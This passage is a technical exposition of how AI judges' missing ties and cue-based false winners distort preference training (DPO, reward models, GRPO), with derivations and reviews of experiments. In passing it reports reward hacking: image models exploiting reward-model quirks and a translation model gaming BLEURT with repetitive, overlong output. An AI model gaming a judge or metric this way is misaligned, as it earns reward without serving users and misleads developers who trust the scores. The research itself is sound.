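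Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model's own probabilities can serve as the reward for an answer y:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training keeps the two close. A margin of m means training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by e^(m/β). The same factor applies when reinforcement learning fully optimises a model against a reward model, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the frozen copy.

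### False winners between equal answers

Suppose that answers A and B are equally good, and that the judge names A the winner with probability q and B otherwise. With m = r(A) − r(B), the expected loss is

L(m) = −q ln σ(m) − (1 − q) ln σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − q. It rises steadily with m and is zero where σ(m) = q, so the loss is lowest at

m = ln(q / (1 − q))

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training with the Bradley–Terry loss brings the predicted win probabilities as close as the model allows to the win rates in the data, whether or not those rates reflect quality.

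If the judge picks winners at random, q is 0.5 and the best margin is 0, so the false winners add noise without creating a consistent preference. If the judge follows a cue, the reward model learns the cue. If a judge chooses the decorated copy in 85.8% of equal pairs, as GPT-5.5 did in the study by Zhao and colleagues, and never declares a tie, q is 0.858 and the best margin is about 1.8. The margins calculated here are illustrations, not measurements from trained models.

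A margin of 1.8 is large enough to affect choices between unequal answers. If 80% of people prefer one answer for its quality, the matching margin is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the rewards for quality and decoration add up, the reward model gives a higher score to a decorated answer than to a plain one that 80% of people would choose for its quality.

When best-of-N selection chooses between two otherwise equal answers, the size of the margin makes no difference because the higher score always wins. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model used to pick good answers only has to get the order right. In DPO and reinforcement learning, the size of the margin matters, and a low β magnifies its effect. With q = 0.55, a judge leans only slightly towards decoration and the margin is 0.2. But at β = 0.1, the fully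 trained model's odds of writing the decorated version instead of the plain one are about seven times what they were before training. In practice, training often stops before it reaches this optimum.

### One label per pair

The derivation assumes that q comes from many verdicts on the same two answers. Sun and colleagues point out that in practice, developers usually compare each answer with another only once. The observed rate for any single pair is therefore 0% or 100%, and the formula would give an infinite margin.

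Training still works because a reward model predicts scores from features that many answers share, so q is better understood as a rate across all pairs that differ in the same feature. If a judge picks winners at random in 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, and only one answer in each pair shows citations, the estimated margin for citations will typically differ from zero by about 0.06. With 100 pairs, the difference will be about 0.2.

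*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example of this averaging. In a widely used dataset from Anthropic, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The dataset labels the first answer the winner, but ten reward models trained on the data gave the two answers an average margin of only 0.0027.

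Random false winners do more harm if the model memorises individual pairs, because it then learns a separate preference from each accidental label. Lambert notes that developers commonly train reward models on the data only once to avoid this overfitting. Collecting a few labels per pair does not remove the risk, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time, and the margin that best fits those labels is then infinite. They expect DPO to suffer more than training with a reward model, because reward models in practice tend to underfit such labels, which keeps the margins finite.

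Errors unrelated to quality can still correlate by accident with another feature of the answers. For example, a judge that always chooses the first answer produces random winners if the developer shuffles the order. But if one model's answers always come first, training on the judge's verdicts teaches a preference for that model's style.

The formula is also less exact when one answer is an edited copy of the other, as in the decorated pairs. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit such data, because it gives each answer a single score regardless of which answer it is compared with. If the model does not fit, training finds the closest approximation. In their simulation, after 131,072 records, the predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model suited the data and 6.6 points when it did not. A margin of 1.8 for decoration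 would therefore be approximate even after long training.

### Dropping the judge's ties

Giving the judge a tie option does not necessarily reduce the bias in training. Let w be the share of equal pairs on which the judge chooses the decorated answer, l the share on which it chooses the plain one, and t the share it calls ties. If the developer drops the ties, the best margin is

m = ln(w / l)

If the developer instead counts each tie as half a win for each answer, it is

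m = ln((w + t/2) / (l + t/2))

The second margin is closer to zero whenever the judge leans one way and declares any ties.

| Verdicts on equal pairs: decorated / tie / plain | Ties dropped | Ties counted as half-wins |
|---|---|---|
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% / 49% / 11% | 1.29 | 0.60 |
| 51% / 49% / 0% | No finite optimum | 1.13 |
| 85.8% / 14.2% / 0% | No finite optimum | 2.57 |

The third row is close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts on the same equal pairs, and the last row shows GPT-5.5's. Claude correctly declared a tie on nearly half of the pairs. If a developer drops the ties in the third row, the decorated copy wins every remaining record, q becomes 1, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Counting the ties as half-wins gives q = 0.755 and a margin of 1.13, which is less than the 1.39 for a quality difference where 80% of people prefer the better answer. Claude chose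 the plain copy in 0.2% of comparisons, so dropping the ties from its actual verdicts would give a margin of about 5.5, which is still enough to outweigh most differences in quality.

Dropping ties makes little difference early in training, because a tie counted as two half-wins pushes equally in both directions when the margin is zero. Once the margin is positive, the tie pulls it back with a strength of σ(m) − 0.5, which is 0.255 at a margin of 1.13. This pull strengthens as the preference for decoration grows, so a developer who stops training while the margin is still small may see almost the same result with or without ties.

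Forcing the judge to choose can do less damage than dropping its ties. Liu and colleagues show that if raters choose at random whenever they would have declared a tie, the forced choices have the same effect on average as half-wins. A judge that picked winners at random on 49% of pairs and chose the decorated answer on the other 51% would also produce a margin of 1.13. This holds only if the forced choices are random. If the judge tends to pick the decorated answer when it has to break a tie, the margin will be higher.

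Other training losses limit the margin. Lambert describes conservative DPO, which assumes that a fixed share of the labels are wrong. If that share is 10%, the margin for a cue that wins every comparison stops at ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, instead of growing without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO, whose target for a single pair is proportional to q − 0.5. Dropping the ties in the third row would raise q − 0.5 from 0.255 to 0.5, nearly doubling the target. Both methods limit the model's learned preference for decoration but don't prevent it.

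A developer can also train on ties directly. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the derivation of DPO does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer can replace it with a model that gives ties their own probability. If the two older tie models are fitted to the third row, with settings that produce 20% ties on equal items, the best margin is 1.42 under Davidson's model and 0.88 under Rao and Kupper's. Both margins are finite, but they are above zero because the judge favoured decoration every time it named a winner.

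### Ties that hide a real difference

A judge can also declare a tie when one answer is better. If a developer counts these ties as half-wins, the learned margin shrinks. If the developer drops them, the margin may be about right, but there are fewer records to learn it from.

The correct way to handle ties depends on how they arise. If one answer is four times as strong as the other, the true margin is 1.39. With the same tie settings as before, if the verdicts follow Davidson's model, dropping the ties recovers 1.39 exactly and counting them as half-wins gives 1.10. If they follow Rao and Kupper's, dropping the ties gives 1.63 and counting them as half-wins gives 1.34. At this moderate tie rate, the learned margin has the correct sign in every case.

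The loss is more serious for a judge that ties too readily. Liu and colleagues derive how much half-wins shrink the margin under Rao and Kupper's model. A threshold that produces 20% ties on equal pairs shrinks the margin by at most about 4%. A threshold that produces 80% shrinks it much more, and small margins lose the largest share. A true margin of 4 falls by about a third, to 2.56, while a true margin of 0.5 falls by nearly two-thirds, to 0.18.

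Under the strictest of Zhao and colleagues' instructions, GPT-5.5 declared ties in 98% of comparisons between a complete answer and one with weaker support, an extreme case, and picked the complete answer in the rest. Humans preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs, so training on their preferences would give a margin of about 2.3, even if the other nine pairs counted as losses. Training on GPT-5.5's verdicts would give a margin of 0.04 if ties counted as half-wins, and dropping the ties would leave only two verdicts in every hundred to train on.

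Having fewer records matters most when the quality is subtle. Suppose an improvement in clarity wins 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a margin of 0.41. With 1,000 records, the typical error in the estimated margin is about 0.06. If the judge ties on 90% of the pairs and the developer drops those pairs, the typical error rises to 0.20, about half the margin.

Pukdee and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that small differences are harder to learn. They trained models on two sets of scores that ranked the answers identically, but one set had larger gaps between neighbouring answers. Models trained on the larger gaps ranked answers more accurately, especially when data were scarce. Their advantage was greatest on the pairs whose original scores were closest.

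Preference training also depends on which differences between answers the records cover. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them on general requests. A model trained on the SHP dataset had the smallest average margin, 8.8, but ranked 78.4% of test pairs correctly. Models trained on two safety-focused datasets had margins above 10 but ranked only 74–75% of pairs correctly, probably because their records covered fewer of the differences that mattered in the test. Dropping ties could similarly leave a subtle quality out of the data altogether if the judge rarely notices it.

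False winners and missed ties matter little when developers build pairs with a wide gap in quality. Lambert reports that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion. A judge would have little reason to declare a tie on most of these pairs. But such pairs are less suited to teaching the fine distinctions between two answers from one capable model.

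Developers can keep some information about close pairs by recording the strength of each preference. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) sets the target probability to σ(γg), where g is the quality gap the judge reports and γ is a scaling factor. A gap of zero gives a target of 50%, and a large gap gives a target near 100%. The benefit depends on whether the reported gaps reflect real differences in quality. If the judge reports a large gap because one answer has citations, the model will learn that preference as firmly as it would from a forced choice.

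Using preference strength in training is not always worth the effort. Llama 2's training required a larger margin for pairs with a larger reported gap in preference, but according to Lambert, the Llama 3 team removed this requirement because the improvements diminished at scale.

### Small score differences in reinforcement learning

So far, each record has named a winner. A judge that scores answers separately can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, and equal scores then have a different effect. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the developer compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group. The advantage of answer i is

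A_i = (r_i − μ) / s

where r_i is its reward, μ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Dividing by s removes the scale of the rewards. If four answers receive 7.00, 7.00, 7.01 and 7.00, their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 and −0.58. The advantages are the same for four answers to a mathematics problem that receive 0, 0, 1 and 0 because only the third is correct. A difference of one hundredth of a point therefore affects the update as much as the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update from the reward.

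Typical code softens this effect slightly. The version that Lambert prints adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation, which also avoids dividing by zero when all scores are equal. It calculates the standard deviation with a function that by default divides by one less than the number of answers, so its advantages are somewhat smaller than the usual textbook formula gives.

| Rewards | Textbook formula: third answer / others | Typical code: third answer / others | No division by s: third answer / others |
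|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 1.50 / −0.50 | 0.75 / −0.25 |
| 7.00, 7.00, 7.01, 7.00 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 1.47 / −0.49 | 0.0075 / −0.0025 |
| 7.0000, 7.0000, 7.0001, 7.0000 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 0.50 / −0.17 | 0.000075 / −0.000025 |
| 7.00, 7.00, 7.00, 7.00 | Undefined | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The constant therefore matters only when the differences are about as small as the constant. At a difference of 0.01, it reduces the advantages by 2%.

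GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in a group of two answers, any difference in reward becomes a full win. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the advantages in such a group depend only on which reward is higher. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the same point and leaves out the division in its main experiments.

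This complicates the case for breaking ties with finer scores. On the pairs that GPT-4o still tied on a 99-point scale, its unrounded averages picked the better answer barely more often than chance. In GRPO, these nearly random differences would produce updates as large as those from clear differences. Errors with no pattern would tend to cancel out over many prompts, but a small, steady bonus for citations would favour cited answers every time.

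Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as in the last column of the table, restores the difference in scale. But it also gives less weight to rare successes on hard problems, as Lambert explains. When only one answer in a large group is correct, the standard deviation is low, so dividing by it increases that answer's advantage. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards and a pass rate p, a correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). This is 2.65 when one answer in eight succeeds and 1 when half do. The division is therefore easier to defend for rewards that reliably check correctness than for a judge's nearly equal scores.

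### Win rates in place of scores

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied text-to-image models and called the inflated value of a tiny score difference an "illusory advantage". When reward models gave nearly equal scores to similar images, GRPO magnified the differences, and the image model learned to exploit the reward models' quirks. With UnifiedReward as the reward model, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, colours became oversaturated.

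Their remedy compares every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate, the share of the other images it beats, as its reward. On their benchmark of how well images follow instructions, the original model scored 61.3 out of 100. Training on HPSv2 scores lowered this to 58.8, training on UnifiedReward scores raised it to 63.6, and training on win rates raised it to 69.5. Training on win rates also gave the best results on three measures of image quality not used in training.

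The win rates came from a different reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format. The results are for images, and language models may behave differently.

Win rates do not solve the problem of false winners. Wang, Li and colleagues still divide by the standard deviation, and they see the wider spread of win rates as a benefit, which it is if the comparisons reflect real differences. Suppose instead that four answers are equally good, and the judge correctly ties the three plain ones but prefers the decorated fourth to each of them. If only wins count, the win rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the decorated answer again gets an advantage of 1.73. If the judge had declared a tie in every comparison, all four win rates would be equal and the group would produce no update.

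## Experiments that keep, drop or force ties in training

When a judge finds two answers equal, a developer can keep the tie as a training label, drop the pair or force a winner. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* quotes two recipes from 2024 that avoid ties. To train Llama 3 with DPO, Meta used only pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and discarded pairs of similar answers. For Qwen2, Alibaba sampled several answers to each prompt and paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Both companies have since released newer models and may handle ties differently in them.

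Other recipes force a winner. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, GPT-4 scored each answer separately. A popular version of the dataset labels one answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) prints a pair from this version that asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both answers say that she was a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave both 8.5. The dataset still labels one as chosen, the answer that ends with "Confidence: 95%".

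*Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) also forces a winner when scores tie. It trains models to reframe how people explain events. A language model judge scores several reframings of the same text, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a DPO pair, with ties broken at random. This is harmless when only some reframings share the top score, because the rejected one is still worse. But when all of them have the same score, the winner and loser are both random. A lenient judge could cause this often. If it independently gives each of eight reframings the top score with 90% probability, all eight will tie 43% of the time.

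### Dropped, forced and kept ties in translation and summaries

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* tests keeping, dropping and forcing ties. In its translation experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model translated each sentence 32 times, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored each translation against a human reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one as the nominal winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and 800 of each for French to English.

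The summarisation data had no such scores, so the researchers trained a model with DPO on all the pairs and then, for each prompt, treated the pair with the smallest margin as a tie. This turned about 15% of the pairs into ties.

They then trained models with plain DPO on the clear pairs alone (ties dropped) and on all pairs (winners forced). They also trained two versions that kept the ties, replacing the Bradley–Terry model with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's, set so that equally good answers tie half the time. The table shows the best quality each method reached across the values of β tested, followed by the distance from the starting model, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if training has not changed the model's probabilities. Quality is the BLEURT score for translations and, for summaries, the percentage of comparisons won against human-written ones.

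| Treatment of ties | Chinese to English | French to English | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 / 0 | 74.8 / 0 | 37.5 / 0 |
| Dropped | 67.1 / 29.0 | 76.5 / 10.7 | 71.5 / 57.1 |
| Winner forced | 66.6 / 18.2 | 76.4 / 8.5 | 69.5 / 70.7 |
| Kept, Rao–Kupper | 67.1 / 11.7 | 76.6 / 13.3 | 68.0 / 12.5 |
| Kept, Davidson | 67.1 / 13.3 | 76.6 / 10.3 | 71.5 / 54.1 |

The Chinese figures leave out one run with dropped ties, discussed below, that gamed the metric.

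Forcing winners lowered scores only slightly at the best settings. The loss was half a point for Chinese and a tenth of a point for French, and two other translation metrics showed no loss for French. The two-point loss on summaries could be due to chance, because the test had only 256 summaries. Still, dropping ties gave better summaries than forcing winners at all six values of β tested with both, by 1 to 7 points.

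Keeping the ties avoided most of this loss, and for Chinese it reached the same quality with less than half the change to the model. The results were less favourable for French, where the tie-aware models scored slightly higher than plain DPO on BLEURT but lower on BLEU, a metric based on matching words and phrases (at best 37.8, compared with 38.9 when the researchers dropped ties).

These runs cannot show how much of the benefit came from the ties, because the tie-aware losses also treat clear pairs differently. With these settings, Rao and Kupper's version pushes a clear pair apart with a strength of 0.75 at a margin of zero, compared with 0.5 for plain DPO. Davidson's push fades more slowly than plain DPO's as the margin grows. Training the tie-aware versions on clear pairs alone would have separated the two effects, but the researchers did not do this.

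### Why ties hold a model closer to its starting point

For Chinese at β = 0.7, the trained model's distance from the starting model was 44.1 with plain DPO and 13.3 with forced ties added. The distance fell because the best margin for a pair without a consistent winner is zero, which leaves the model's relative odds of writing the two answers unchanged. Half of the translation pairs had no consistent winner.

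That pull can be useful when the judge overlooks a fault. With ties dropped and β = 0.1, the Chinese model wrote repetitive translations about three times as long as the references. BLEURT did not penalise the repetition and gave this model the highest score of all, 67.7. On COMET, another metric, the model fell from 77.9 before training to 70.2. With forced ties at the same β, the translations were only 16% longer than the references and COMET rose to 80.0.

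Pairing the best answer with the worst therefore does not protect against a biased judge, since the judge may give its highest score to the answer that best exploits its bias. Keeping ties limited the damage here, but not in every case. One French model trained with ties, using Davidson's version at β = 0.5, wrote translations more than four times as long as the references.

### What training without ties teaches about equal answers

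The researchers also tested whether the Chinese models could recognise equal pairs. They built 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs from new sentences and labelled each pair from the model's margin, using Rao and Kupper's rule to decide which margins counted as ties. The table shows the results at β = 0.1. The last column is the standard deviation of the margins on tied pairs, which would be zero if a model gave both answers in every tied pair the same reward.

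| Treatment of ties in training | Clear pairs right | Tied pairs right | Average margin, clear pairs | Spread of margins, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Winner forced | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Kept, Rao–Kupper | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 | 1.3 |

The model trained without ties often had an almost certain preference between two translations that BLEURT scored nearly the same. These preferences went in both directions, so they averaged only 0.7. This might not affect the average quality of the model's translations, but it would matter if a developer used its rewards to judge other answers. The margins on tied pairs were typically larger than the average margin on clear pairs, so a large margin was poor evidence of a real difference.

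Forced winners reduced this problem, even though each one trains the model to prefer one of two equal answers. This is probably because the winners had almost nothing in common. In a check on the summaries, the researchers swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and retrained the model. The win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference well within chance, so the labels had carried little information.

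The answers that an AI judge wrongly declares winners often share a feature, such as citations or Markdown. The forced winners in these experiments don't follow a consistent preference like this, so a judge that has one could do much more harm than the experiments measured.

### Ties from GPT-4's scores and from human votes

Guo and colleagues trained models on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the AI judge, GPT-4, had given equal scores to both answers in 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of pairs. Plain DPO treated one answer in each tied pair as the winner. The researchers' method, TODO, kept the ties by using Rao and Kupper's model, with a threshold at which equally good answers tie about 24% of the time.

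The next table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with plain DPO first and TODO second.

| Model | Before preference training | No ties | 10% ties | 20% ties | 30% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69.3 | 66.2 / 71.0 | 70.6 / 71.1 | 70.8 / 71.2 | 65.6 / 67.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.1 | 70.8 / 71.0 | 70.7 / 70.9 | 70.4 / 71.0 | 70.5 / 71.1 |

TODO had the higher average in every case, but it had nearly all of that advantage even when trained without ties. Adding ties raised its best average by less than 0.2 points for either model. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how its loss treats pairs with a clear winner, the same complication as in the translation experiments.

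Plain DPO on Mistral-7B gained more than 4 points when the training data first included tied pairs with a forced winner, and lost more than 5 when their share rose from 20% to 30%. Unstable training is a more likely explanation than the forced winners, because there is no obvious reason they would help at first and then hurt so much. The benchmarks are also a poor test of preference training, since Llama 3 scored about the same before it as after.

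A more relevant test is whether the trained models favour the answer that the judge or voter preferred. For this test, Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on votes from Chatbot Arena. This is the only one of these experiments on answer generation to use ties that people declared. The figures are accuracy on pairs with a clear winner.

| Training data | DPO, no ties | DPO, winner forced | TODO, no ties | TODO, ties kept |
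|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| Arena votes, 17% ties | 77.5% | 76.3% | 76.8% | 78.5% |

Forcing a winner lowered accuracy by a little over a point on both datasets. Keeping the ties raised accuracy on the human votes but lowered it on GPT-4's scores, possibly because equal scores from GPT-4 are a less reliable sign of equal quality than a human tie. However, none of these differences is conclusive, because the UltraFeedback test had 1,500 pairs, which gives each figure a typical error of about one point. The UltraFeedback training sets were also all the same size, so each added tie replaced a pair with a clear winner, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy.

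The results differed for the quality of the written answers. On the Arena data, plain DPO's MT-Bench score rose from 5.50 to 5.71 out of 10 with forced ties, and TODO's rose from 5.52 to 5.83 with the ties kept. GPT-4 Turbo gave these scores, so they reflect another AI judge's preferences.

Some methods that don't account for ties did as well. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen reference model, reached 77.8% accuracy on UltraFeedback when trained without ties, higher than TODO trained with or without them.

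### Ties that AI judges declared

Liu and colleagues used two AI judges, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to look for ties in the Anthropic dataset that includes the question about outdoor running. Each judge had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the two answers in a pair were equally good. Llama answered "yes" for 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs (about 0.5%), and Qwen did so for 3,553 (about 2.2%).

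Both rates are far below human tie rates in other datasets, the lowest of which is about 11%. The Anthropic data contain no human ties to compare them with, but the ten reward models mentioned earlier gave many of the pairs a margin close to zero. One judge declared about four times as many ties as the other, so the number of ties available for training depends heavily on which judge a developer uses.

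The researchers then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on mixtures of tied and clear pairs, once with plain DPO and once with a version that keeps the ties. One of the two large models labelled the ties and the other compared the results. The version that keeps ties won more often as the share of ties increased, and won clearly when every training pair was a tie.

That last result is stronger evidence against forcing winners than for learning from ties. DPO normally starts from the frozen reference model, where every margin is zero. A zero margin already minimizes the loss for a tie, so a tie-aware model trained only on ties has almost nothing to learn and should change little. Plain DPO, by contrast, learned the dataset's winners on the same pairs. The AI evaluator was therefore roughly comparing a model trained on forced winners with one that had hardly changed, and it preferred the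 one that had hardly changed.

People chose the winners in this dataset, and some of their choices may have reflected real differences that the AI judge missed. The evaluator might have missed the same differences, which would favour the model that ignored them, and people did not check the results.

With Qwen as the labeller and Llama as the evaluator, the tie-aware version did somewhat worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen labelled too many pairs as ties. But the evaluator changed along with the labeller, so the weaker result could also come from Llama's preferences.

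### Correcting for ties nobody recorded

A dataset without a tie option may still contain ties that raters broke at random, which shrink the learned margins, as the earlier calculation showed. Liu and colleagues tested this in a simulation with known rewards. They trained one reward model on data that kept the ties and another on data that replaced each tie with a random winner. The second model's margin errors were larger by 0.021 when equal answers tied a third of the time, and by 0.035 when they tied 82% of the time. The larger errors support the theory, but their importance can't be judged without knowing how large the true margins were.

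They also adjusted the DPO loss to offset this shrinkage, assuming that people would have called equal answers ties two-thirds of the time. On the Anthropic data, the adjustment raised a very small model's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4%. Excluding comparisons that the evaluators called ties, a larger model trained the same way beat plain DPO 55.8% of the time according to Llama and 53.7% according to Qwen.

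Better margins do not explain the gain in accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher reward, and random tie-breaking shrinks a margin without changing its sign. The adjustment probably helped by changing how strongly each pair influenced training. Accuracy started at 53.3%, barely above guessing, so it had plenty of room to improve.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a different approach, in which the reward model assigns a probability to each possible rating of an answer. This can express doubt about an answer's quality, but the training loss has no place for equality. The predicted chance that the chosen answer wins is the chance that its rating is strictly higher:

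P(chosen wins) = Σ_s P(chosen rated s) × P(rejected rated below s)

Suppose two equally good answers each win half of their comparisons. If the model always rates both 5, neither can win, so the loss is infinite. The loss is lowest, at 0.69 per record, if the model always rates one answer 5 and the other 1 or 9 with equal probability. Records with forced winners would therefore teach the model to vary its rating of one answer, when it should always rate both 5.

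The paper adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to show the model which ratings are plausible for an answer. Two answers could both be labeled good, but training still pushes their ratings apart within the range for good answers.

### Filtering by the size of the gap

Developers can also filter out pairs with close scores, whether or not the judge called them ties. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such pairs are for training. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and used DPO to train a separate Llama-3-8B model on 5,000 pairs from each. Models trained on larger gaps won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge.

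A possible reason is *likelihood displacement*, in which DPO lowers the probability of both answers in a pair. The loss depends only on the difference between the two, so it can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less likely. Pang and colleagues suggest that very similar answers make this worse.

The experiment does not show how much of the harm came from false winners. A pair with a small gap may have a correct but subtle winner, a wrong winner or none. The three groups may also differ in their questions and in the quality of the chosen answers.

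Raising the score-gap threshold from 0.5 to 1 would discard about four times as many UltraFeedback pairs. Of the dataset's 61,000 pairs, 7,387 (12%) have a gap below 0.5, and about half have a gap below 1. A single threshold may not suit every model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises selection methods that treat quality as a property of the data alone and overlook the model being trained.

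Pang and colleagues keep the close pairs but train on them differently. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps, starting with the largest. It then uses ordinary supervised training on the rest, which makes the chosen answer more likely and ignores the rejected one. They report better results than plain DPO on three benchmarks scored by AI judges, and cite earlier work in which filtering out difficult pairs hurt DPO on truthfulness.

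Supervised training on the chosen answers should soften the effect of a false winner. If both answers are good, the model still learns to write a good one, and the training does not directly make the other less likely. It would not remove a consistent bias, though. If the chosen answer is usually the one with citations, the model will see more examples with citations.

### Teaching a judge to declare ties

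The experiments so far used ties as labels for training a model that writes answers. A developer can also train the judge itself, where ties are simpler to handle because "tie" is one of the verdicts the judge can write. Ai and colleagues used plain DPO to train Qwen3-8B as a judge on human verdicts about advertisements. When the annotator had declared a tie, "tie" was the chosen response and "A" and "B" were both rejected. When the annotator had picked a winner, that verdict was the chosen response and the other two were rejected.

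The researchers also added each comparison with the order reversed, so that favoring one position would not help. Every human verdict produces pairs that set "tie" against a version, so they removed some of those pairs at random to keep the data balanced. The final sets had 23,530 training pairs for marked advertisements and 21,381 for unmarked ones.

As described earlier, training more than doubled the judge's tie recall for both marked and unmarked advertisements. For unmarked ones, recall on human verdicts for A also rose from 12.2% to 49.6%, while recall on B fell only slightly from 66.7% to 63.3%. The judge therefore did not recognize more ties by giving up correct winners. Most of the improvement came in the first two of five passes through the data, which suggests the pattern was not hard to learn.

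This is good evidence that developers can teach a judge when to declare ties, at least on a narrow task. The test used new conversations but the same kind of comparison as the training, and Ai and colleagues did not test whether the judge also handled ties better on ordinary answers. The higher recall would be weaker evidence if the trained judge also declared many false ties, and the published results do not include its tie precision. The labels also came from people. A judge trained on another AI judge's verdicts would presumably learn to declare ties as rarely as that judge does.

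### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments isolates the effect of AI judges declaring too few ties. In the translation experiments, an automatic metric determined the ties. Guo and colleagues counted equal scores from pointwise judging as ties, and such scores are common even from judges that rarely declare ties in direct comparisons. Liu and colleagues used ties declared by AI judges, but people chose the winners. In all three studies, training that kept ties also used a different loss from training that did not.

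In a direct test, one AI judge would compare the same set of answer pairs twice, first with a tie option and then without it. The developer would then train three otherwise identical models, one without the tied pairs, one with the winners the judge picked when it had no tie option, and one with the ties kept. All three could use plain DPO, because entering a tied pair twice with opposite winners counts it as half a win for each answer. A fourth model, trained on the same pairs but with ties declared by people, would show how the judge's missing ties affect the trained model. People would then have to compare the resulting models, since an AI evaluator might reward the same features that produced the false winners.
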